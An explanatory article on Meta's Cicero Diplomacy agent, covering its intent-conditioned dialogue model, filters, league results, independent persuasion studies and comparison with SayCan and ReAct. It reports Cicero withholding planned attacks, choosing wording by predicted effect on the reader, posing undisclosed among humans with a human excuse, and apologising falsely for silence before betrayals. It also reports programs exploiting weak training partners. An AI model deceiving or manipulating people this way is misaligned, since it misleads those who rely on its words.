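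Because an action covers all of a player's units, one intent can contain both halves of the bargain, with Italy supporting the attack on Bohemia and an Austrian army in Serbia supporting Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria. In the example, Cicero replies to Italy, "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL." The dialogue model picks each word at random from the more probable ones, so the same intent can produce many different drafts.

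Another example shows how much the intent affects what Cicero writes. The researchers gave the dialogue model three intents for England in the same position and had it write to France, Germany and Russia each time. When England intended to carry an army to Belgium, it asked France and Germany for support there. When England intended to carry the army to Norway and send a fleet against Russia in the Barents Sea, it told Germany about both moves but asked Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway.

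The question to Russia contains nothing false, but it leaves out the attack. The model wrote the same question under the third intent, in which England had no plans against Russia. Posting as MetaAI_Official, Cicero's developers acknowledged that it could withhold details from a player it meant to attack, but insisted that the dialogue model always received the action Cicero really intended.

The researchers gave the dialogue model Cicero's real plan, not a false one, even when Cicero was about to attack someone. They did this to make Cicero as honest as possible and to help it coordinate with allies. Bakhtin and colleagues mention two disadvantages. The model might tell a victim where the attack was coming, and it had few good examples to imitate because people rarely announce a hostile move to its target.

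### Did the intents improve the messages?

To measure the effect of the intents, the researchers compared the full dialogue model with two simpler versions. One had only the conversation as input, and the other also had the board and recent orders. Two expert Diplomacy players judged whether the unfiltered messages each model wrote in 126 situations fitted the board, fitted Cicero's plan, and were notably good compared with what an average person would write.

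| Input to the dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Showing the model the board accounted for most of the improvement in how well its messages fitted the board. Adding the intents helped most on the other two measures, raising the number of messages that fitted the plan from 105 to 117 and the number of notably good ones from 37 to 47. The model with only the conversation did surprisingly well at fitting a plan it had never received. This is probably because many messages don't mention specific moves and so can't contradict a plan, and because the conversation often makes the plan easy to guess.

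Both experts co-wrote the paper. They did not know which model had written which message, which limits the scope for favouritism, but they had chosen the situations themselves because they found them interesting. Bakhtin and colleagues report no ratings of human messages on the same scale, so we can't tell whether 37% is better or worse than a typical player would do.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step when it predicts a human message. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and the measure doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. With only the conversation, the model's perplexity was 8.02. Adding the game state lowered it to 7.94, and adding the intents lowered it to 7.70. The second drop shows that the intent labels contained information about the messages that the board and the conversation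 did not.

A message can fit the plan and still fail to persuade anyone. An independent team ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and concluded that Cicero played better than its opponents but was still limited at persuasion (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*).

### Filtering out nonsense

Cicero sent about 130 messages in an average league game. At the 13% rate found in the experts' test, about 17 of them would have been inconsistent with the board. The rate may have been lower in less interesting positions, but even a few such messages could make Cicero lose an ally. They could also make its later messages worse, because a language model tends to imitate what is already in the conversation.

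The main defence against nonsensical messages was a set of 16 classifiers, programs that estimate whether a message is nonsense. The researchers created many bad messages to train them by damaging human ones. For instance, they replaced "Paris" with "Picardy", or removed the last few messages from a conversation so that the reply no longer made sense. They also blanked out half the words of a message and had a weaker language model fill the gaps without access to the board, which tended to produce fluent sentences with wrong details.

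Some classifiers targeted mistakes that the dialogue model made often. It miscounted, for example getting the number of a player's armies wrong by one or two, and it struggled with negation and with giving reasons. For the classifier that targeted bad reasons, the researchers took human explanations up to a word such as "because" and had a weak model write the rest.

Cicero dropped a message if any of the 16 classifiers rated it too likely to be nonsense. On 362 messages that experts had labeled as sensible or nonsense, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense. On the 1,448 messages that the researchers used to choose the thresholds, they caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages. Since only 348 of those messages were nonsense, the classifiers must have rejected more than half of the sensible ones.

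Rejecting a good draft does little harm if the model can write another, and in the league the classifiers discarded 53% of its drafts. A more serious risk is that strict filters let through only bland messages like "ok", which contain nothing to get wrong. Bakhtin and colleagues found little sign of this. Filtering reduced the median message length by 7.3%, and by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

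Some contradictions still got through. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice. Later it wrote that it was not a fan of the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

Simpler rules dealt with other problems. Cicero could not repeat a message word for word within a turn or send two very short messages in a row to the same player. The researchers also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model had learned from human players to talk about personal lives and past games, which Cicero didn't have. They blocked insults with a separate list, since standard filters for offensive language would not have worked in a game where "Let's attack France" is an ordinary remark.

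Filtering could cause trouble if it left Cicero with nothing to send. Miller told SuperDataScience about a player who had received no answer from Cicero, perhaps because the filters had rejected all its replies, and wrote to ask where it was. Cicero apologised and said, "I was on the call with my girlfriend".

### Checking a message against the plan

The dialogue model did not always follow its intent, so Cicero also checked each message against the action it planned to play. It used an action-prediction model to estimate the probability of that action before and after adding the message to the conversation. Cicero discarded the message if it lowered the probability by more than 0.005. For example, a message promising to leave Munich alone would fail this test if Cicero was about to attack Munich.

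The evidence for this check is thin. The researchers calibrated it on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people, and experts had found that only 20 of these contradicted the intent. The check caught 13 of those 20 (65%). With so few cases, the true rate could easily be as low as 40% or as high as 85%.

The check also removed 24% of the messages that did not contradict the intent, or about 18 harmless messages for each contradiction it caught. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself thought this mattered little, since many of the rejected messages were "generic waffle". In the league, the check removed 19% of the model's messages.

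If the final version contradicted its intent as often as the early one had, and the check caught 65% of those cases, about one contradictory message per game would have got through. The check also covered only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so a false statement about next year could pass. Posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, Cicero's developers fairly described the check as removing "the most egregious cases".

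### Checking what a message would cost

The value filter is meant to catch messages that are sensible and true but would be a mistake to send because they leak Cicero's plans. For example, if Cicero is about to attack Munich, a message telling Germany so would easily pass the check against the plan, but Germany would then defend Munich.

Cicero has the dialogue model write eight candidate messages. For each one, Cicero runs the planner as if it had already sent the message, which gives a new forecast of what the recipient will do. It then calculates the expected score of its intended action against that forecast. If Cicero intends to attack Munich, a message that makes Germany more likely to defend Munich gets a lower value.

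The filter acts only if the highest of the eight values exceeds the lowest by at least 0.007, about 5% of an average player's score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. Cicero then drops the three messages with the lowest values and chooses at random from the other five. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. They didn't have Cicero always send the highest-valued message because they wanted to prevent the worst mistakes without restricting the dialogue too much.

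Because the forecast comes from the planner, Cicero is also less likely to overestimate how persuasive its messages are. For example, it would give a lower value to a message falsely thanking Germany for agreeing to abandon Munich than it would if the forecast came from imitation alone.

Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations. When they preferred one of the two, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. This is better than chance, but the filter still often rejected the message the experts preferred.

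When Cicero plans an attack, the value filter tends to reject messages that reveal it, and the check against the plan tends to reject messages that deny it. Messages about something else, like England's question to Russia about Norway, are the most likely to pass both.

With the value filter, Cicero chooses wording by its predicted effect on the reader, aiming to raise Cicero's score. This also complicates the idea that the language model merely puts the planner's decisions into words. The selection is weak, since it removes only the worst three of eight messages.

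### When to write, and to whom

Cicero also has to decide when to send messages. A player who rarely writes will find few allies, and one who answers everything within seconds may look like a machine. The researchers trained another model, the message scheduler, on human games to predict whether a player would write to a particular person and, if so, how long they would wait first. Cicero ran it separately for each of the six other players.

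The predicted waiting times were unusable. The archive didn't record when each turn began and ended, so the scheduler often planned messages for just before the deadline or after it. In the league, the researchers used only the scheduler's decision about whether to write. Cicero sent the message after 15 seconds, or as soon as it had finished planning and writing if that took longer. To make Cicero reply fairly readily, they had it stay silent only if the scheduler put the probability of silence at 75% or more. On 59 test messages, this rule agreed with human judges 92% of the time about whether to answer.

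Copying the average player would still have made Cicero too quiet. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The scheduler also received only the conversation and the board, not the intents. If the planner had just found a promising joint attack with Italy, that could not affect whether the scheduler had Cicero write to Italy.

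The researchers added two rules to make up for this. During the first two years of the game, Cicero tried to write to every player at least once per turn. After that, it tried to write to any player it would cooperate with under its first plan of the turn, such as by one supporting the other or both attacking the same enemy. The second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of the later turns, but accounted for less than about 16% of the messages.

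Normally, any new message would make Cicero start planning and writing again. With six talkative opponents and five-minute turns, it might never have finished a message, so the machine handling each conversation restarted only when that player wrote. A message to France might therefore not reflect something Germany had written a few seconds earlier.

A message from Germany does not make Cicero's scheduler reconsider whether to write to France. Suppose Cicero has promised to support France's move into Burgundy, and Germany then makes a better offer. The planner can drop the support at once, but this change does not trigger a message to France. Unless France writes again or Cicero already has another message to send, France may learn of the broken promise only when everyone's orders are revealed.

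## How well did Cicero play, and how much did its talking help?

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net and averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Players had five minutes for each negotiation turn, so that they could finish a game within two hours. Players could not see each other's usernames during a game, and nobody told them that one of their opponents was a program.

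Bakhtin and colleagues stress that Cicero's average score was more than double that of the people it played. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% left 74.2% for the other six players, or 12.4% each. A better comparison is with the 14.3% that an average player would score, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

### What "top 10%" counts

Cicero's average score ranked 10th among the 83 participants, including Cicero. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game with it, and one good game is enough for a high average. Without the 37 people who played only once, Cicero ranks fourth of 46, which is the basis for the claim that it finished in the top 10%. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games.

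Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which had 21 participants. Participants could play up to six games, and their best three decided their rank. This rule favours those who play more games, and only six participants played five or more.

These rankings are rough because they count only games that included Cicero, and most people played few of those. Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error for Cicero's average.

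The players in the league also varied in skill. Fourteen people averaged a score of zero, 13 of them after a single game, and the paper does not report how highly rated the opponents were. The league is good evidence that Cicero played much better than a typical blitz player, but it was not comparable to the matches in which programs beat champions at chess and Go.

The short turns may also have helped Cicero. A person had five minutes to hold up to six conversations and enter orders, while Cicero could work on all six at once. Bakhtin and colleagues expect slower formats to be harder for a program, because people then negotiate in more detail. Cicero's short memory for conversation would also have been a bigger problem in slower games.

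We can't tell from the league score how much of Cicero's success came from talking. SearchBot and Diplodocus, Meta's earlier programs, had scored about as well against people in no-press games, where players can't talk. The opponents and rules were different, so we can't compare the scores directly, but they show that good planning can earn a score of this size without negotiation.

### Taking Cicero apart

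To find out which parts of Cicero mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time and ran simulated games. In each test, one player faced six copies of either Cicero or an "imitation agent", which chose its moves and the subjects of its messages by copying what highly rated people tend to do. Each test ran for 280 games, with the single player taking each of the seven powers 40 times. The margins of error are all below 2 percentage points.

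| The single player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
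| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | not tested |

Talking seems to matter a great deal against the imitation agents. Cicero lost more than half its score when it sent no messages, but only about 6 points when the researchers replaced the value function it had learned through self-play. Oddly, Cicero did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, without the intents and filters that made its messages more sensible.

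Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the number of messages. Filters discard many drafts, so a version without them sends more. Across all the versions they tested, the score against imitation agents rose almost exactly in line with the number of messages, and their content made no visible difference. In human games, people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. An imitation agent learns this pattern and becomes friendly towards anyone who writes a lot. The same weakness let Russia's false thanks redirect an English army. The researchers warn that such tests may be an unreliable way to judge dialogue.

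Copies of Cicero were much harder to persuade. Sending four times as many messages raised the score against them from 14.3% to 15.7%, an increase close to the margin of error, and removing the intents and filters made no difference. Cutting off dialogue altogether lowered the score by about a quarter, to 10.5%. That version could not read messages either, so the drop may have come from sending no requests for help or from receiving no information about its neighbours' plans.

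The planner mattered more than talking in these games. When Cicero used a value function learned only from human games, its score fell to 8.2%. An imitation agent, which does no planning, scored 4.5%. But people are less gullible than the imitation agents and less calculating than Cicero, so the value of talking to people could lie anywhere between the two columns. The league version of Cicero used the settings that made it send four times as many messages.

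### Did talking help it coordinate with people?

The league games offer more direct evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often a player ordered support for another player's move and that player actually made the move. Cicero gave or received an average of 2.6 of these coordinated supports per game, while its human opponents averaged 3.5. The researchers also compared what the other players went on to do with the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. Cicero would have averaged 2.1 with those orders and 1.6 with the ones Diplodocus would have chosen.

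The conversation within a turn therefore gave Cicero about one extra coordinated support every two games. Support orders that changed the outcome of a move or a defence followed a similar pattern. Cicero averaged 1.5 per game, compared with 1.1 for its orders before the conversation and 1.7 for people.

These numbers probably understate the value of talking. The orders at the start of a turn already reflected conversations from earlier turns, and the count leaves out cooperation that needs no support order, such as an agreement to leave a border undefended. Still, people coordinated more often than Cicero and scored less than half as much, so better coordination can't be the reason it beat them. The most likely explanation is its choice of moves.

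Talking can also keep an alliance going after Cicero makes a move its ally dislikes, and counting supports would not show this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who worked on Cicero. He recalls that Cicero often stopped writing to an ally when it was about to make such a move, because its filters rejected every draft. It would then open the next turn by apologising for not seeing the ally's message in time. According to Zijlstra, this worked "surprisingly well" as long as Cicero did not repeat the excuse to the same person. Players often accepted it as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a better position. This is one team member's recollection, with no count of how often it happened.

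### Cicero against itself, with and without sensible messages

An independent team led by researchers at the University of Maryland tried to separate Cicero's talking from its planning. Wongkamjan and colleagues first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen powers could send messages and the other four played in silence. The team tested three levels of communication, with 60 games for each:

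- Cicero's ordinary messages in full.
- Only those messages that discussed moves or other game actions, which a separate program picked out.
- Random messages from old Diplomacy games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year but not to the situation on the board.

The games stopped after 14 turns of movement. The team then used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how the starting power and the type of message affected a player's final number of supply centres. Playing France added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia, the middling power (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best type of message, which was limited to game actions, added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither this type nor Cicero's ordinary messages did significantly better than random ones.

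Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as support for their view that Cicero wins through tactics. The comparison with France gives a sense of scale, but because the same planner chose the moves for every power, it measures the advantage of a starting position rather than of good planning. The interval also doesn't rule out a useful effect, since its upper end of 0.9 centres is almost a fifth of the 4.9 that an average player would hold if the players owned all 34.

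A larger limitation is that all the listeners were copies of Cicero. Its planner discounts messages that conflict with the sender's interests, and Meta had already found in its own tests that writing more to Cicero achieves very little. Random messages might have done far more damage with a human ally, who would wonder why their partner had stopped making sense.

### Two dozen games with people

The same team then ran 24 games between Cicero and people it recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. Negotiation turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and a game took about three hours. The players knew beforehand that they would face a program.

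Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games. Copies of the same program may also cooperate more easily with each other than with people, as Meta's no-press experiments had shown for DORA.

The average number of centres at the end of the game is a fairer measure, because it compares people and Cicero in the same starting position.

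| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better than people with every power, although the difference was small for Italy and very large for Austria and Turkey. With the seven powers weighted equally, Cicero finished with an average of 6.0 centres and people with 3.3. Some of the human averages come from very few games; only five people played England, for example. Even so, both these results and the league's indicate that Cicero usually outplays the people it meets.

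### Who persuaded whom?

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation. For Cicero, they used the moves in its intents. They counted an attempt as successful if the listener's final orders included a move that the speaker had suggested and the listener had not already planned. For example, England persuades Germany if Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests it.

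About 8% of messages contained an attempt to persuade, whether a person or Cicero wrote them. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9%. Cicero was also harder to persuade. People changed its plans in 8.6% of their attempts, and other copies of Cicero did so in 7.0%.

The researchers used software to find suggestions in the messages. In a sample they checked, 81% of the cases it had marked as persuasion were correct, and it had found 72% of the real ones. These errors seem too small to explain why people were twice as successful as Cicero, unless the software handled messages from people and from Cicero very differently.

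Cicero looks weaker when judged by its rate per attempt than by its total influence. Its copies sent people 6,960 messages, three times as many as people sent each other. At the reported rates, the copies would have changed people's orders about 60 times over the 24 games, and people would have changed each other's about 40 times. A player who makes many suggestions will probably have more of them ignored.

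People may also have resisted Cicero's suggestions because they suspected that a machine was making them. Bakhtin and colleagues mention that in an earlier no-press experiment, several players tried to work out which player was the program so they could attack it. In the 24 games, people lied to Cicero more often than to each other and suspected its messages of being lies about twice as often, although by the researchers' measure it broke fewer commitments than people did. The low success rate therefore reflects both what Cicero wrote and how people felt about Cicero. In the league, where players had no warning, the same messages might have persuaded more of them.

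Players' comments suggest that Cicero's messages had weaknesses too. In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, while 31% said the same of other players. Jonathan May, one of the paper's authors, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from his university. "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage," he said. That goes further than the evidence, because experts on Meta's team had found that most of the dialogue model's messages fitted its plan, and garbage messages would be unlikely to have changed people's orders in one attempt out of nine.

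*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero's moves and messages as advice for people. The researchers ran 12 games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, they randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, then measured how many centres the player gained or lost.

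Players did best with both kinds of advice. Suggested moves alone helped slightly, but players given only suggested messages did worse than with no advice. These effects were small, but they fit the idea that Cicero's messages are useful mainly together with its plans. Beginners accepted 33% of the suggested moves and only 6% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6% of the moves and 3% of the messages. Players said the suggested messages worked for quick, simple exchanges but not for more complicated situations, and often didn't suit the player's alliances.

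### Why people spotted Cicero in one study and not the other

No message sent during the 40 league games showed that a player thought they were facing a program. One person mentioned in a post-game chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. In the later study, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to guess which of their opponents were machines and concluded that people could identify Cicero "reliably (but not perfectly)".

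The F-score measures how well players identified the machines. It combines the share of their accusations that were right with the share of the machines they found, and a perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of movement to 0.81 at the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the researchers calculated the F-score in the usual way, with Cicero as the positive class, a player who called every opponent an AI would have scored about 0.8. The scores may have risen during the game because players learned to recognise Cicero's style, or because they became more willing to call any opponent an AI. In the survey, only 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs, and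 33% disagreed.

Players also faced different conditions in the two studies. League players had no particular reason to look for a machine, had five minutes a turn, and played against one copy of Cicero and five people in each game. In the later study, players knew that a program was taking part, had to guess who it was, and had twice as long to read its messages. They could also compare several copies of Cicero in the same game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed in the league partly because players were short of time and partly because people sometimes make similar mistakes. The league shows that Cicero could avoid suspicion among busy people who weren't expecting a program, but it didn't test whether they could have identified Cicero if they had tried.

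### Was it human-level negotiation?

Bakhtin and colleagues claim human-level performance at Diplomacy, and the league results support that, at least for fast games against a mixed field. These results do not show that Cicero negotiates as well as a person, because a player's score combines planning and talking, and a program with a much better planner can win with mediocre negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) similarly points out that research on the game has often emphasised final results more than the dialogue.

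Cicero sometimes negotiated well. In one test game, it played France and one of the researchers played Turkey, and both wanted Tunis. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey replied that those targets were impossible, Cicero described a route for the fleet in Greece through the Ionian Sea to the waters off Rome. Turkey agreed that Cicero was right. Cicero won the argument because it had found a good plan for Turkey and could explain it. However, the researchers chose this example to show a success, and the persuasion rates suggest that Cicero had such successes less often than people did.

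The evidence suggests that talking helped Cicero somewhat but was not why it beat its opponents. Cicero coordinated better after talking than before, and it did worse against copies of itself when the researchers cut off its messages. But people still lost to Cicero even though they coordinated more than it did and persuaded each other about twice as often.

Neither study directly measured how much Cicero's messages helped it against people. Researchers could test this by putting one Cicero into games with six people, keeping its planner the same, and varying whether it sends its usual messages, a restricted set or none. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a small experiment of this kind, with five to ten games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves.

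## How does Cicero differ from systems in which the language model makes the plan?

In Cicero, a planner chooses the moves and a language model writes messages about them. Two well-known systems from the same year, SayCan and ReAct, leave much more of the choice of actions to the language model. SayCan controls a kitchen robot, while ReAct answers questions, plays text games and shops on a mock website. We can compare how the three systems divide the work, but not their success rates and scores, because SayCan and ReAct don't negotiate with anyone.

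### A robot looks for a sponge

Suppose someone spills a drink in an office kitchen and asks a robot for help. A language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't operate it. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan to restrict the language model's plans to things the robot can do.

The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". SayCan doesn't have the language model write a plan freely. Instead, the model gives a probability to each skill's description as the next step in a reply to the person. A value function then estimates how likely the robot is to complete each skill from its current position. SayCan chooses the skill with the highest value of

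p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the robot completes the skill, given its situation).

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3 (the numbers here are invented). No sponge is within reach, so the value function gives the robot a 0.1 chance of picking one up and a 0.9 chance of finding one. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes to find a sponge. SayCan adds this step to the text and scores every skill again, repeating the process until "done" scores highest. In the researchers' own example, the robot found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the person.

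Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a replica of an office kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when it used only the language model's scores. The value function helped most on 11 instructions that depended on where the robot was or what it was already holding, raising the success rate from 18% to 64%.

SayCan's value function estimates whether the robot can do something, but not whether doing it would help. If the robot is standing next to an apple, picking up the apple gets a high value no matter what the person has spilled. Only the language model connects the skills to the request, and it accounted for about two thirds of the planning errors. On long tasks, it often chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects.

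### Reasoning and acting in the same text

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a language model without a separate value function. They prompted the model to write short passages of reasoning, which they call thoughts, as well as actions. A program carries out each action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

The researchers describe this as enlarging the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. A thought is an action from L. It changes nothing in the outside world, but the model reads it before writing the next step.

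In one test, the model had to judge the claim that the Bermuda Triangle is a region in the Pacific Ocean. It wrote that it needed to search for the Bermuda Triangle and find out whether it was in the Pacific, then gave a search command. The program returned text from Wikipedia. The model wrote that, according to this text, the region was in the western North Atlantic, and ended the task by declaring the claim refuted.

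No other component compared this search with alternatives or estimated whether it would be useful. If Wikipedia had no page with that title, the program would still have run the search and returned a list of similar titles. The researchers limited the possible harm by letting the model use only Wikipedia, a text game and a mock shopping site where it couldn't make real purchases.

Writing thoughts seemed to help. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games with its best prompt, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. Each prompt contained two worked examples. An older program trained on about 100,000 expert examples per task type completed 37%.

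Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failed attempts at answering questions and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning. In some of these, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and ReAct had no separate planner to break the loop.

### One decision in each system

The table compares these two decisions with the example from Cicero in which Austria attacks Bohemia and wants Italy's support.

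| | Cicero | SayCan | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | Attack Bohemia and ask Italy for support | Find a sponge | Search for "Bermuda Triangle" |
| Where the goal is | In the value function, which estimates final scores | In the person's instruction, which the language model reads | In the task description, which the language model reads |
| What proposes actions | A language model that predicts orders, and a policy learned through self-play | A fixed list of skills, which the language model scores | The language model |
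| What can veto an action | The planner, if another action has a better expected score | The value function, if the robot would probably fail | No separate component |
| What the language model outputs | Predicted orders and, separately, messages | A probability for each skill | Thoughts and commands |
| What a person can inspect | Planned orders, forecasts of other players' moves and expected scores | Both probabilities for every skill | The thoughts, commands and results |

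If a version of SayCan for Diplomacy made Austria's decision, only the language model would judge whether attacking Bohemia was a sensible step towards winning, while the value function would estimate whether the attack would succeed. With ReAct, the language model might write a thought about Italy's recent messages, then ask for support or order the attack. In Cicero, the planner compares the expected final scores of the available moves, and the language model that writes to Italy has no part in that comparison.

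### Is Cicero the inverse of these systems?

Cicero can be called the inverse of SayCan and ReAct in how it gets from plan to message. In ReAct, the language model writes a thought and then an action that should follow from it. In Cicero, a planner chooses the action first, the dialogue model writes a message to fit it, and a filter removes some of the messages that contradict the action.

The word fits less well in the other direction, from other players' messages to Cicero's plan, because the anchor policy is itself a language model. It takes Cicero's conversations as input and helps draw up the planner's shortlist. Much as in SayCan, a language model suggests actions and a value function helps choose among them.

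Most of Cicero's parts are language models. It uses seven kinds of model during a game, counting the 16 nonsense classifiers as one kind. Five are language models trained further on Diplomacy. They write messages, predict orders from conversations, predict what people would write about, detect nonsense and decide whether to write to someone. The other two are the policy and value function from self-play, which take the board as numbers and don't receive messages.

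The rules that SayCan and Cicero use to choose an action are also similar. Choosing the highest product, as SayCan does, is the same as choosing the highest sum of logarithms:

ln p(the robot completes the skill) + ln p(the skill is a useful next step).

Cicero chooses its own orders by maximising

expected score + 0.003 × ln p(the action under the anchor policy).

Both rules add a measure of value to the logarithm of a language model's probability, but they give the language model very different amounts of influence. If SayCan's language model assigns one skill a ninth of the probability of another, SayCan chooses the less probable skill only if the robot is more than nine times as likely to complete it. In Cicero, a small gain in expected score is enough to offset the same ratio, although the language model has more influence on its forecasts of what other players will do.

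The value function's weight matters less than what it measures. SayCan's value function measures whether the robot can carry out an action, so even a perfect one could lead the robot to fetch the wrong thing if the language model misunderstands the request. Cicero's planner, however, may still find a good move when the anchor policy misreads a message, as long as the shortlist contains one.

Cicero keeps its goal outside its language models, which is a more precise description than "inverse." Its value function estimates how well a move serves that goal, so the language models don't have to. ReAct keeps its goal inside its language model. SayCan is in between, since its language model estimates which actions would help and a separate value function estimates which are possible.

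### An older way to divide the work

Bakhtin and colleagues place Cicero in a long line of dialogue systems that use one module to decide what to communicate and another to word it. One such system, described in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), haggled over second-hand goods from the classified advertising site Craigslist.

The system has three parts. A parser uses hand-written rules to turn each message into a simple act, so that "I am willing to pay $15" becomes propose(price=15). A manager then chooses the next act, such as a counter-offer at a particular price. Finally, a generator picks a sentence that someone used in a similar situation and fills in the new price. The generator is much simpler than Cicero's dialogue model, but both put another component's decision into words.

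He and colleagues separated the parts because reinforcement learning tends to ruin a program's language when it adjusts the words directly. To test this, they trained some programs to choose words and others to choose acts, with rewards for a good price, a fair deal or a long conversation. For each reward, the word-based program's three most common sentences made up more than 80% of what it wrote about the Craigslist items. One program, rewarded for long conversations, kept telling a seller "it's in good condition condition".

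People rated how human the programs' behavior seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The word-based programs scored between 1.7 and 1.9 after reinforcement learning, while the act-based ones scored between 2.8 and 3.0. Real people scored 4.3.

Rewarding a dialogue model for winning can lead it to develop repetitive or strange language that happens to work on a training partner. Meta's researchers avoided this problem in Cicero by using reinforcement learning only for the parts that read the board.

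However, separating strategy from wording did not guarantee a good strategy. The act-based program that was rewarded for a good price learned to name a price and insist on it. It reached a deal in only 22% of its Craigslist negotiations, compared with 91% for people negotiating with each other. He and colleagues attribute this to the simulated partner used in training, which often gave in after a few rounds, whereas real people became annoyed. Cicero's imitation agents similarly became friendly towards anyone who wrote to them a lot, so in both cases a program could do well by exploiting a weakness that real people don't share.

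### What a separate planner makes easier

A separate planner does most of the search for legal and strong moves, so the language model has less to do. This may be one reason Cicero works with a fairly small dialogue model. The model has 2.7 billion parameters, while PaLM, the language model in the main SayCan and ReAct experiments, has 540 billion. The tasks are too different for us to say how much of this gap the planner explains.

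Developers can also change the strategy without retraining the language model. For example, He He and colleagues used the same sentence generator in programs designed to get a good price, reach a fair deal or have a long conversation. Similarly, Meta's researchers could give Cicero a different value function without changing its dialogue model.

Another advantage is that people can read Cicero's plan. It consists of exact orders, so anyone who reads the final version knows what Cicero is about to do. They can also see that one move has an expected score of 0.20 and another 0.17, but the value function doesn't show why the scores differ.

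ReAct's thoughts contain reasons, and people can edit them. In one ALFWorld game, the model failed after writing something false about its situation. A person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a later thought, and the model then completed the task. This shows that the thoughts can affect what the model does, but it is only one example.

Other researchers doubt that the thoughts explain ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld comes mainly from how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could affect the results. If this is right, a sensible thought followed by a sensible action is weak evidence that the thought produced the action.

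### What it costs

Cicero's planner needs a precise language for actions. Diplomacy already has one, because players write their orders in a standard notation and the rules determine which are legal. Most negotiations have no such language. Even for haggling over prices, He and colleagues had to write rules to recognise each kind of act, and they used fewer than ten kinds.

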